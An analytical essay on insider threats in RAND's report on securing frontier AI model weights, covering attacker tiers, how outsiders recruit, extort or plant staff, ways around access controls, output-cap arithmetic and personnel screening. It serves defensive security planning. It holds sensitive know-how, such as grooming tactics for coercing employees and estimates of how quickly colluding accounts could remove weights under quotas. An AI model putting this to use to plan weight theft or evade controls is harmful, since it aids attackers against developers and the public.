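# Insider threats in RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" report: who they are, how they are used, and who can succeed

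## Where insiders fit among the report's attackers

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the nonprofit research organization RAND published in May 2024, examines how an attacker might steal the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and what security a developer would need to prevent the theft. Much of the risk the report describes comes from insiders, who are people with legitimate access to an organization's systems, premises or information.

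Theft is attractive because training a model is expensive and running a finished one is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 750 words. Besides computing power, a thief would need only the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training, and might work that out from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the techniques behind AI progress, likewise observes that a stolen weight file is useful at once, with no further research. A leak is also permanent. By early 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked; the 2024 report cites press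 coverage of leaks at Meta and Mistral.

Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley of RAND wrote "Securing AI Model Weights" with Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. The report is for information security teams at frontier AI companies and for policymakers who deal with those companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published voluntary policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities, but such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. The team hoped a common vocabulary would let outsiders understand which attackers a company's defences could stop.

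"Securing AI Model Weights" covers theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It leaves out sabotage of a model, misuse through its ordinary public interface, and theft of training data or source code. The focus on weights matters for insiders because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, which for a frontier model already ran to terabytes in 2024. An insider who wants the weights has to move a very large file across a network or onto a device, which the defender can watch for and restrict.

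### Three linked scales

The study is based on three lists. The first contains 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights or taking them, in nine categories that range from exploiting outdated software to seizing a data center by military force. The second sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The third defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each the protection a system needs to stop attacks in the tier with the same number.

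Feasibility scores based on expert opinion connect the attack vectors, attacker tiers and security levels. Each score, from 1 to 5, rates how likely a single operation by an attacker of a given tier is to succeed using a given vector. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching tier scores above 1. For example, finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it start at SL2. This rule served as a guide, and the levels were adjusted in repeated rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

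RAND defines the tiers by people, time, money and starting position:

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organization |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
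| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months (for the group) | Up to $1 million (for the group) | Group: major attack infrastructure, no access. Insider: significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
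| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These figures are rough upper limits on a continuum, and they describe operations rather than organizations. A capable hacking group that picks its targets at random is running an OC2 operation, even if it could run a more advanced one. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5.

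The tiers' titles are only illustrations, and where a title and a definition disagree, the definition governs. The title of OC3 mentions "insider threats" without qualification, but the definition is about insiders with significant access to sensitive resources, such as a senior member of the research team. A receptionist who turns against the company hardly fits that description, but doesn't fit OC1 or OC2 either, because both definitions rule out any existing access to the organization. The report's general advice is to choose the tier that fits an operation best and adjust the defences where it fits badly. For a low-level insider, that probably means OC3, with some allowance for how little the person can reach.

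### The mixed third tier

Four of the report's five attacker tiers each describe one kind of attacker, and they differ in overall capability. OC3 instead combines a criminal group that has skill and money but no inside access with an employee who has access but perhaps little else. "Securing AI Model Weights" acknowledges the mixture and justifies it on the grounds that "the levels of investment required to robustly defend against them are comparable". It adds that the specific measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes those needed against either.

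A lone engineer with a grievance has a working login, knows where the company keeps the weights and knows which colleagues pay attention. A group of ten professional hackers with a million dollars and several months has none of this and must first break in. One common way is to take over an employee's account or laptop. The company's systems then face much the same problem in both cases, because someone is using a valid account to request something they should not have. Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights hampers both attackers. So does a permitted interface, an approved way of working with the weights that makes copying them hard. RAND likewise notes that work against insider threats reduces the risk from outsiders who masquerade as employees.

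Some of the largest items in SL3 also protect against both insiders and outside attackers. The benchmark includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, and a well-funded outside team that tests the company's systems by attacking them. The testers receive employee credentials so that they can simulate attacks by insiders as well as outsiders.

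Other measures help against only one of the two attackers. Regular screening of staff with access might catch the engineer's grievance before it leads to theft, but it does nothing to stop hackers abroad. Installing critical security updates on personal devices within two days hinders the hackers but has little effect on an engineer who already has permission to log in. Suppose that defending against either attacker alone costs C, and that measures worth S serve both purposes. Defending against both then costs 2C − S. A company that worries only about hackers would therefore pay C − S extra for protection against its own staff, which is a small expense if the overlap is large and a considerable one if it is small. The report does not quantify its judgement, so readers cannot tell how large the overlap is.

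The grouping is therefore reasonable for planning defences, because defending against the engineer and the hackers takes much of the same expensive work. It is much weaker as a description of an attacker, because attackers who cost the same to defend against can still differ in how likely they are to attack and how good they are at any particular method. The scoring makes this worse. Each OC3 score reflects whichever member of the tier is most capable with that vector, so a high score for finding zero-days is little evidence that the engineer can find them.

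Putting insiders in OC3 also means that the first two security levels do not cover them. At SL1, the company trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company devices. SL2 is much stricter and calls for guarded data centers, encrypted weights and physical security keys for logging in, but everyone on the relevant development team can still access sensitive assets. The company logs what team members do with the weights, which might deter a cautious thief and would help investigators after a theft, but would not stop a determined thief.

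"Securing AI Model Weights" states that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders, and in the same sentence calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". The model omits them because SL2 corresponds to OC2, and an OC2 attacker starts with no access. The omission is easy to miss. A company could fully meet the SL2 benchmark, and accurately say so, without giving any assurance about its own staff.

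### Attacker or instrument

An insider can be the attacker, someone who decides to take the weights and uses their own position to do it, but an insider can also be used by another attacker. RAND covers this second role mainly under Human Intelligence, a category of attack vectors that work by influencing people or organizations, including bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

The same engineer could act alone or for a state. If the engineer copies the weights out of resentment and tells nobody, the operation belongs in OC3 and is limited to what one person knows and can do. If a foreign intelligence service pays the engineer to copy them, the operation belongs to the service and probably falls in OC4 or OC5. The engineer provides access, and others can provide technical skill, a way to get the file out and time to prepare. A colleague might not notice any difference between the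 two cases, but the second is much harder to defend against because the engineer has help with the problems that might have stopped someone working alone.

It can be hard to distinguish an insider acting on their own from one an outsider is using. Under bribes and cooperation, "Securing AI Model Weights" includes disgruntled employees who want revenge and ideological employees who serve a cause. These people may already have had a plan of their own when an outsider found them. The outsider can encourage the grievance and lie about who is asking, so an employee may believe they are acting on their own when someone else is directing them.

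"Securing AI Model Weights" notes that insider threats span many of its attack categories, not only Human Intelligence. An engineer working alone is not bribing or extorting anyone, but might use a poorly protected extra copy of the weights or plug an unauthorized device into a company machine, which are vectors from other categories. The 2026 follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five tiers unchanged but clarifies that "without authorization" refers to the taking or transfer of information, not to the attacker's login. Under this definition, an employee who is allowed to read a file but passes it to a rival is acting without authorization.

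"Securing AI Model Weights" attributes a large portion of insider risk to staff who mean no harm. It counts their mistakes under the attack vectors those mistakes make possible, such as social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attack), exposed credentials and faulty configuration. One of its examples of faulty configuration comes from Microsoft, where in 2023 an access token that granted more access than intended exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The Human Intelligence scores therefore measure only part of the risk that staff pose.

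The distinction between attacker and instrument matters most in the upper tiers, because "Securing AI Model Weights" states that each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. OC3 includes insiders with significant access to sensitive resources, so an OC4 operation must also be able to use such access, in addition to its 100 specialists, $10 million and state backing. This is an inference, since the definition of OC4 does not mention a person inside the target. But the report lists existing access to the organization among the factors combined in its single scale, along with funding and expertise, and it is hard to see why the rule would apply to the other factors but not to access.

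The rule is a planning assumption for defenders, not a forecast. A country that runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year surely does not have a senior researcher in place at every target. But a company that wants protection against OC4 has to design its system for an attacker who may start inside, and several of the SL4 measures make sense only on that assumption. For instance, the place where the weights are stored has to be guarded so that neither one person nor two people acting together can get to it without someone else's approval.

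## How outsiders recruit, coerce and plant staff

An attacker with nobody inside a company can recruit an employee, send in someone new, or pressure the company itself. RAND divides these methods into five attack vectors. Bribes and cooperation, extortion, and candidate placement target individuals, while organizational leverage attacks and organizationally approved access target the organization that employs them. Any of the five may be only one step in a larger operation, such as giving hackers a way into the network.

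Attackers often begin by looking for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential. Commonly, a stranger with a false identity then proposes a business deal or an academic collaboration. Another common approach is to show romantic interest. RAND notes that both approaches are well known at conferences, in places where the target group socializes, and online.

### The false-identity argument

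RAND argues that approaching staff is easier and safer for the attacker than most people suppose. People tend to imagine a foreign agent who must openly ask an employee to betray the company. A loyal employee would probably refuse, and might report the agent. Against this picture, the argument has four premises:

1. The recruiter can pose as anyone and can lie about what they want.
2. The recruiter can therefore choose an identity and a purpose that suit what the employee already believes.
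3. People are more willing to help with something that seems to serve their own goals than with something they recognize as a betrayal.
4. An employee who reports the approach can only describe the invented identity, which does little to expose the attacker.

If the premises hold, fewer employees refuse, and each refusal costs the attacker less.

Nevo, the report's lead author, gave examples of how outsiders might use employees' beliefs to recruit them in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). An employee who thinks AI should be open to everyone might hear from a group that claims to be working for that. One who wants companies to be more transparent might meet a supposed journalist who promises to report on the model's capabilities and never release it. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast might be told that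 a leak would remove companies' financial incentive to develop it.

The argument has a limit, because an engineer asked to copy the weights knows that this breaks the rules, even if the recruiter lies about who wants them. The lie should work best for requests that look harmless, and on people who would break a rule for a cause they believe in. RAND supports the argument mainly by reasoning, and gives no case of an employee who handed over something as closely guarded as model weights after mistaking who the recruiter worked for.

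Even so, it weakens the case for relying on loyalty, which protects a company only when the employee can see that a request is disloyal. Hiring people who care deeply about the company's mission may not help much either, since a recruiter can prepare a story that appeals to their strong shared convictions.

Nevo also thinks no chief executive of a frontier lab has 50 employees whom they could trust with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Suppose one did, and gave all 50 full read access. If each of *n* people is trustworthy with probability *p*, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 50, that is about 64 percent. With ten people it falls to 18 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent with all 50, the executive would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each person.

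The 98 percent figure is illustrative and has no data behind it or stated time period. It is also doubtful that colleagues decide independently, since they share grievances and causes. If they tend to make the same choice, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, although several people might then leak at once. The calculation still shows why a company should limit how many people have access, however well it chooses them.

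### Bribes and cooperation

This vector covers paying or persuading someone to act for the attacker, even if only as a favor. The main risk to the attacker is that the person reports the attempt.

Recruiting an insider can cost little. RAND's example of a paid spy is Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who claimed a purely financial motive, although people who knew him suggested others. Hanssen received more than $600,000 from Soviet and Russian handlers over more than 20 years, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), an inquiry into another spy, Ana Montes. Montes, whom RAND also lists here, cost even less. Cuba paid only some of her expenses, according to the FBI's account as reported by CNN (2016). A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop a state with $10 million to spend on an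 operation.

RAND also counts people who do not realize they are taking a bribe, such as an employee who accepts payment to try out a "great new demo product". In such cases cooperation is close to plain deception, and a recent theft helps show how they differ.

In October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account of the attack. In June an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive in a virtual meeting, and then downloaded malicious code. The hackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control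 of two wallet developers' machines, and launched the theft from one of them. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation.

Nobody in this account agreed to help the hackers. RAND would classify the interview as social engineering, although it began with the same false professional relationship that RAND describes as a route to recruitment. Loyalty might stop an employee from agreeing to give something up, but it offered no protection here because the Binance engineer made no decision about Binance. Someone who is quietly looking for another job also has a reason not to mention an odd interview to the security team.

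By this test, the employee who tries the demo product is in the same category as the Binance engineer, even though money changes hands. RAND concedes that the category's boundaries are fuzzy. The difference matters for defence because screening staff for grievances might find a willing recruit, but it would do little to protect someone who is fooled.

### Extortion

Extortion threatens employees, or their friends and family, with physical, legal, financial or other harm. States can jail people, but RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. More severe tactics are harder and riskier. Getting a local criminal to offer someone $1,000 for a favor is simple, while kidnapping relatives takes far more capacity and puts the attacker at far more risk. RAND cites the accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by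 threatening to kill their families.

An attacker who has no leverage over an employee can create it through a process that Nevo calls "grooming". The recruiter first wins the employee over to a cause and then asks for something slightly improper that seems unimportant, such as a copy of one file. Each later request goes a little further. When the employee finally resists, the recruiter reveals that they work for a foreign intelligence agency and threatens to report the earlier favors, which now look like espionage, to the company or the FBI.

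The false identity makes the first favor seem trivial, and the recruiter creates the threat by dropping that identity later. Nevo concludes that employees should be strict about small boundaries. RAND's SL2 benchmark already includes easy, blameless reporting of lost devices, and employers could treat an early confession of an improper favor the same way. This would take away some of the recruiter's leverage, because the threat works only while the employee fears confessing more than continuing. It would not help someone whose family is in danger.

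### Candidate placement

In a placement, the attacker employs and trains a person before the target organization hires them, and helps them become a strong candidate for a sensitive role. RAND describes placement as much more costly and less opportunistic than recruiting existing staff, but more effective at securing reliable and extensive access. Nevo adds that the person is loyal to the attacker from the first day, and that few organizations would attempt a placement.

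The effort of preparing an agent is easier to justify because the preparation can be reused. Many employers select candidates by similar criteria, so an agent prepared for one needs only limited adjustment for another, and a rejection wastes only the work of that adjustment. An agent with a strong record in machine learning could apply to every leading AI developer. A state can also use agents it trained long before it chose the target, so a young company might receive applications from people whose preparation began before the company existed.

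Kim Philby is one of RAND's clearer examples of placement. According to Nevo, the Soviets recruited him as a student at Cambridge and directed him toward the most sensitive parts of the British government. (RAND says Philby worked for MI5, but the transcript of Nevo's interview corrects this to MI6, the foreign intelligence service.) Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, gave the Soviet Union information about chemical and biological weapons research. RAND does not say when the Soviets recruited him, so his case could equally be one of cooperation.

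The third example, Hanjuan Jin, hardly fits. Jin joined Motorola as a software engineer in 1998. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Woman Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (2012), she pursued a job with Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed products for the military, in 2006, while she was on medical leave. She worked there for some months, returned to Chicago in February 2007 and told Motorola she was ready to come back to work. Within days she downloaded large numbers of technical documents. Customs officials stopped her at the airport with more than 1,000 of them and a one-way ticket to China.

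Nothing in this record suggests that anyone sent Jin to Motorola, where she had worked for about eight years before she approached Sun Kaisens. The trial judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, which would have required proof that she meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that she would. In *United States v. Jin*, the appeal ruling that upheld the conviction, Posner (2013) explained that the trial judge thought she was guilty of espionage too, but not beyond a reasonable doubt. Jin maintained that the documents were study aids. She looks most like an employee who decided to take her employer's secrets to her next job.

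Montes, by contrast, looks more like a placement than RAND's listing suggests. She spied for Cuba as an analyst at the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) until her arrest in 2001. RAND lists her under bribes and cooperation because Cuba recruited her for her opposition to U.S. policy in Central America. But Cuban intelligence recruited her in December 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she made her first secret trip to Cuba the following March. When she joined the DIA in September 1985, she was "already a fully recruited Cuban spy", according to the FBI account that CNN reported.

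It is less clear whether Cuba steered Montes to the DIA. She insisted that it had not, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, but during plea negotiations in 2002 her lawyer said the Cubans had specifically targeted her to apply there and had helped with the application. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* describes allegations that Marta Rita Velazquez, a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University, introduced Montes to a Cuban intelligence officer, accompanied her to Cuba for training and helped her get the DIA job. A court would still have to test these charges. Judged by timing and training, though, Montes was a placement at the DIA and, before that, a cooperating insider at the Justice Department.

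Montes's case suggests that placement can take much less effort than RAND implies. Cuba found a graduate student with the right views who already worked for the government, so it did not have to build a candidate from nothing. Montes applied to two other government bodies at the same time as the DIA. One rejected her, and the other offered her a job after she had committed to the DIA. She needed little preparation for the DIA, and later said that when she arrived she did not know a corporal from a colonel.

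The Montes case only partly supports the false-identity argument. Nevo cites her as someone the Cubans did not need to lie to, because she shared their aims. But in the inspector general's account, her recruitment began with a pretext. A fellow student asked whether she would meet some friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated. The "friends" turned out to be a Cuban intelligence official, and over dinner she agreed at once to work through the Cubans to help Nicaragua. The translation request got her to the meeting, but she knew she was working for the Cubans throughout the next 16 years.

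Nevo places some hope in colleagues because, he says, they often suspect a compromised employee. But their reports help only if investigators can find something to confirm them. One official called Montes disloyal around the time she joined the DIA, and a DIA employee raised concerns about her again in 1996. A security review found too little evidence to justify going further, and she spied for five more years.

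Montes memorized documents and typed them up in the evening, so she did not have to take them home. A thief could not do this with model weights, which are too large to memorize.

### Pressure on the organization

In an organizational leverage attack, the attacker builds financial or legal power over a company and uses it to obtain access. An investment or grant may look innocent at first and become a means of coercion later. The company may also never realize it was attacked, for instance when an investor promotes a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access. The attacker needs capital or a real business, and probably patience. RAND does not discuss the risk for this vector, but the attack should be hard to recognize because much of the activity is ordinary commerce.

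RAND's example is the U.S. Justice Department's accusation that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, used legitimate business with American companies to steal their trade secrets. As RAND describes it, the alleged conduct is a better example of using business as cover than of coercion. Staff loyalty doesn't prevent this kind of theft and may even help the attacker, because employees who give a partner access are following their managers' instructions.

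With organizationally approved access, some or all of the company's leaders know about the access and cooperate. RAND describes attackers who pay for it, often covertly. Its example, however, is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI could use with a court's authorization to monitor internet use in the late 1990s and early 2000s. (RAND's reference for Carnivore is an FBI page about Hanssen, apparently by mistake.) A government with a court order does not need to pay for cooperation. Its access can be legal, unlike access gained through bribery or blackmail, and the company may have no lawful way to refuse.

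It also falls largely outside the threat RAND analyzes, because most of the report's discussion of states assumes a foreign government acting in secret. But RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

The number of leaders who agree also matters. One executive who secretly sells access is hard to distinguish from any other bribed insider, and controls that require several people's approval might stop them. If the whole leadership consents, or a court compels it to, the company has authorized the transfer, and the people who run those controls will be told to allow it.

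## When authorized users take more than they are allowed

The simplest way for an insider to steal model weights is to copy a file they already have permission to open. Past cases suggest that insiders often take what they can already reach. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 criminal cases in which people took material from the U.S. Department of Defense without permission. In 23 cases, public sources gave both the thief's clearance and the material's classification, and none of those 23 people had taken anything above their clearance. Some of them may still have exceeded their permissions, because a clearance does not entitle its holder to every file at that level.

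RAND covers the misuse of access under several of its 38 attack vectors. Outsiders can use these vectors too, but each is probably easier for someone who already works at the company. None of the 38 is simply "an employee copies the weights". Most describe a way past some defence, and a person with full read access has no defence to get past.

### Ways around the main controls

One of these vectors is an additional, less secure copy of the weights. Research teams make backups and local copies, training produces checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model), and a researcher may forget to delete a temporary copy. The security team may guard the main copy without knowing that the others exist. RAND's examples are mostly accidental exposures, such as the theft of a laptop on which a U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people. A malicious insider has an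 advantage over the laptop thief because they may know where the extra copies are or may have made one for a legitimate project.

RAND's SL2 benchmark allows untracked copies of the weights inside the company's network as long as they meet its security rules. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff cannot make further copies themselves. SL3 also includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that is off limits to all employees. Opening the fake files sets off an alert, though many experts believe decoys are ineffective.

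Alternative access routes are another weak point. Companies need a procedure for people who forget a password or lose a security key, and a way for administrators to get into someone else's account. Many also allow urgent changes without the usual approvals. Companies tend to neglect these routes, though they need not be weaker than the main one. An employee may already have used them, while an outsider has to search for them methodically. At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule. SL5 allows no key recovery, so if someone loses the key to encrypted weights, the company loses those weights for good.

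RAND's "expanding illegitimate access" vector covers attackers who use a small foothold to obtain credentials that open more of the system. In the attack on the Sands Hotel, hackers broke into a poorly protected test server and then extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials. An employee with a valid login to the internal network doesn't need to break in first, so someone in marketing could start by looking for an engineer's password.

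RAND discusses "break glass" access under the same vector. Experts told RAND that even when a system has several layers of encryption and access control, a few people in operations or legal departments may have special access for emergencies, administration or compliance, and might hold all the relevant encryption keys, for example. This access bypasses many defences and opens material that is otherwise hard to reach, and some of the people who hold it have little technical knowledge. RAND worries mainly that attackers will target these people, but the access would be just as useful to a holder who turned against the company. A company that counts only its researchers will underestimate how many people can reach the weights.

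Closing all these routes would still not stop a researcher who has full read access. RAND addresses this in the SL3 benchmark by removing that access.

### Working with weights that nobody can read

At SL3, even authorized users cannot directly read any copy of the weights, because direct access makes copying trivial. They work through a permitted interface, and RAND suggests three kinds.

The most restrictive kind keeps the weights on the server and offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and considers hard to abuse. Members of the public can send text to the model and get text back. Researchers who want to train the model further need more, so they get two functions. One accepts numerical inputs and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients for that layer, which indicate how its results should change, and returns the matching gradients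 for the inputs.

Such functions need careful review because a short program can read every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one. RAND also warns against letting users choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors), run the model with it, and see the result. An engineer could write a loss function that returns the value of one weight, then do the same for the next.

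A more flexible interface lets approved researchers run any code on a secure server but caps how much data can leave it. RAND's example is a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher. RAND estimates that people can read at most about 100 bits per second, so a gigabyte would take two and a half years to read non-stop. The quota is ample for results that a person wants to look at, although a program could use it up by accident.

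For work that needs still more freedom, RAND suggests an isolated room. Engineers can run any code there and see unlimited output, but the computers have no network connection or working external ports, and security measures stop storage devices from entering or leaving. People can take out only what they remember or write down. Of the 45 Defense Department thieves whose methods Jaros and colleagues could establish, 10 memorized information. Model weights are too large to memorize or write down, so the main danger is a smuggled device. Among the same 45 thieves, 17 carried material out in a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. RAND warns that it may become harder to keep digital devices out of the room. The room also costs more than the other interfaces and is harder to scale.

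Any of the three would disrupt research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) requires full access to the weights, so it would not work with any of them.

### How long a theft would take under an output cap

RAND argues that the output cap would make theft too slow to be practical or useful, but does not calculate how long it would take. If the part of the model worth stealing has size *W*, and each of *n* accounts can remove *q* per month, the theft takes *W*/(*nq*) months. For a 1 TB model and a quota of 1 GB per month, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, for example 50. If all 50 colluded, they would need 20 months.

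RAND also gives two example limits on total output. One keeps yearly output below 1 percent of the size of the weights, and the other restricts a server to 400 KB per hour. The table compares these limits with the quotas.

| Example limit | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month, one account | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts | 20 months | 2 months |
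| 1 percent of a 1 TB model a year, all users combined | 100 years | 10 years |
| 400 KB an hour, all users combined | 285 years | 29 years |

These examples are inconsistent. One researcher who uses the full quota removes 12 GB a year, which is more than 1 percent of 1 TB. Fifty researchers could remove 600 GB, or 60 percent. A company that set the quotas without also capping the total would have far less protection than one would expect from the 1 percent figure.

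The 100 GB column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. Versions of a model that store each weight in 4 bits still perform decently. Many models also have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides them into specialized parts, so a fraction of the weights, such as 25 percent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original 1 TB file uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy would take up 250 GB, and a quarter of that would be about 63 GB. Fifty colluding accounts could take that much in less than six weeks.

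RAND expects people to find further savings of this kind. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size, and preferably to allow an even larger margin.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and still not stop theft. RAND still recommends the limits, and at SL4 it extends them to every connection and calls for enforcing them in hardware, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. Its example limit for SL4 is a total of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, at which a tenth of the file could still leave in two years.

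### How many people should have access

At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output cap, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. (The first limit is twice the 50 accounts in the example, so the times would halve if all 100 people colluded.) Each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. Staff must renew their permissions periodically, and no outside service has access to the weights.

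Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless companies aggressively cut the number of authorized people, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself believes that restrictive interfaces can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity.

The arithmetic partly supports RAND. If everyone with access can read the full weights and each person is 98 percent likely to be trustworthy, which is Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance of at least one thief is 87 percent among 100 people and 33 percent among 20. Under an output cap, a lone thief gets 1 GB a month, so a quick theft requires dozens of people to conspire. The argument for limiting access to the low tens of people is therefore strongest for those who can make complete copies, and RAND's limit of 20 is already in that range. A cap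 on each account protects less against a hacker who takes over many accounts at once, since the hacker does not have to persuade anyone.

### Screening, reporting and protection

RAND groups its personnel measures by security level rather than by attack vector, so matching them to the vectors takes some inference. Screening mainly guards against staff who might steal for themselves or accept a bribe. At SL3, the company checks every employee's background and conducts extensive screening every six months of those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems.

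The Defense Department cases suggest that repeated screening is worthwhile, because a check at hiring cannot detect grievances that develop later. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that 74 of the 83 people had chosen their careers or jobs in order to steal. For 20 of the 83, a problem at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision to steal.

For people with direct access to the weights, SL4 adds a reliability program modeled on the US program for staff who work with nuclear weapons. It includes some employee monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behavior, but that at least some forms deter misconduct.

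A planted candidate is harder to screen out, because their preparation would probably cover the hiring checks. In nine of the 83 cases, the person sought a particular job or career intending to steal. SL5 forbids anyone to work with the system unless other trusted staff are present. This rule should help because it applies whatever the person's motive, but it fails if the other staff present are also working for the attacker.

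SL3 addresses extortion by training employees to recognize an approach and giving them an easy way to report it. SL5 adds security guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material. This protection comes late, since even minor criminals can make threats, and RAND does not extend it to employees' families.

RAND's suggestions for SL3 include telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, even if it results from negligence. This might deter a thief, but it could also help a blackmailer, because it would frighten an employee who has already done a recruiter a small improper favor and is wondering whether to confess.

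Two SL4 measures deal with pressure on the company itself. The first is thorough vetting of investors to counter organizational leverage attacks. The second is instructing staff on how to go outside the company, for instance to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access if a senior official is involved, so they can act against an executive who secretly sells access.

Many of these measures depend on people noticing that something is wrong. RAND supports its advice on reporting with the Defense Department study, stating that people noticed concerning behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. This matches the study, in which Jaros and colleagues counted 32 of 83 cases, or 39 percent. But they counted cases in which "someone" noticed, and that person may not have been a colleague. The behavior may also have come after the theft, since some of the 83, such as Ana Montes,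 had been spying for years when they were arrested. Someone reported what they had seen in 23 of the 32 cases, or 28 percent of all 83.

The true share of thieves who show warning signs could be higher or lower. Jaros and colleagues probably missed some signs because they relied on public sources, which are often incomplete. But they studied only people who had been caught, and thieves who worry those around them may be more likely to get caught. The findings also come from one government department and may not apply to private companies.

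The study also did not compare the thieves with honest employees. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and 5 percent of the honest ones do something that worries a colleague. The company would then have about 50 innocent people to look into, and a 39 percent chance that the thief had also worried a colleague. A more specific sign, such as a thief telling someone about the thefts, may be more useful. In 21 of the 83 cases, the thief told someone other than a handler or accomplice, and nine thieves told a professional colleague.

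### Which insiders developers' policies cover

AI developers decide for themselves which insiders their safety policies cover. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the coverage of its ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the levels of protection in its policy. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The senior researcher in RAND's definition of OC3 could well count as sophisticated. A model could therefore meet ASL-3 without the protection against insiders that SL3 requires, despite the similar names.

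Anthropic moved the other way in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. This standard is demanding because controls that rely on senior approval are weakest against the people who give it. However, it is a recommendation to the industry rather than a commitment by Anthropic, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still puts the industry recommendations in a separate section.

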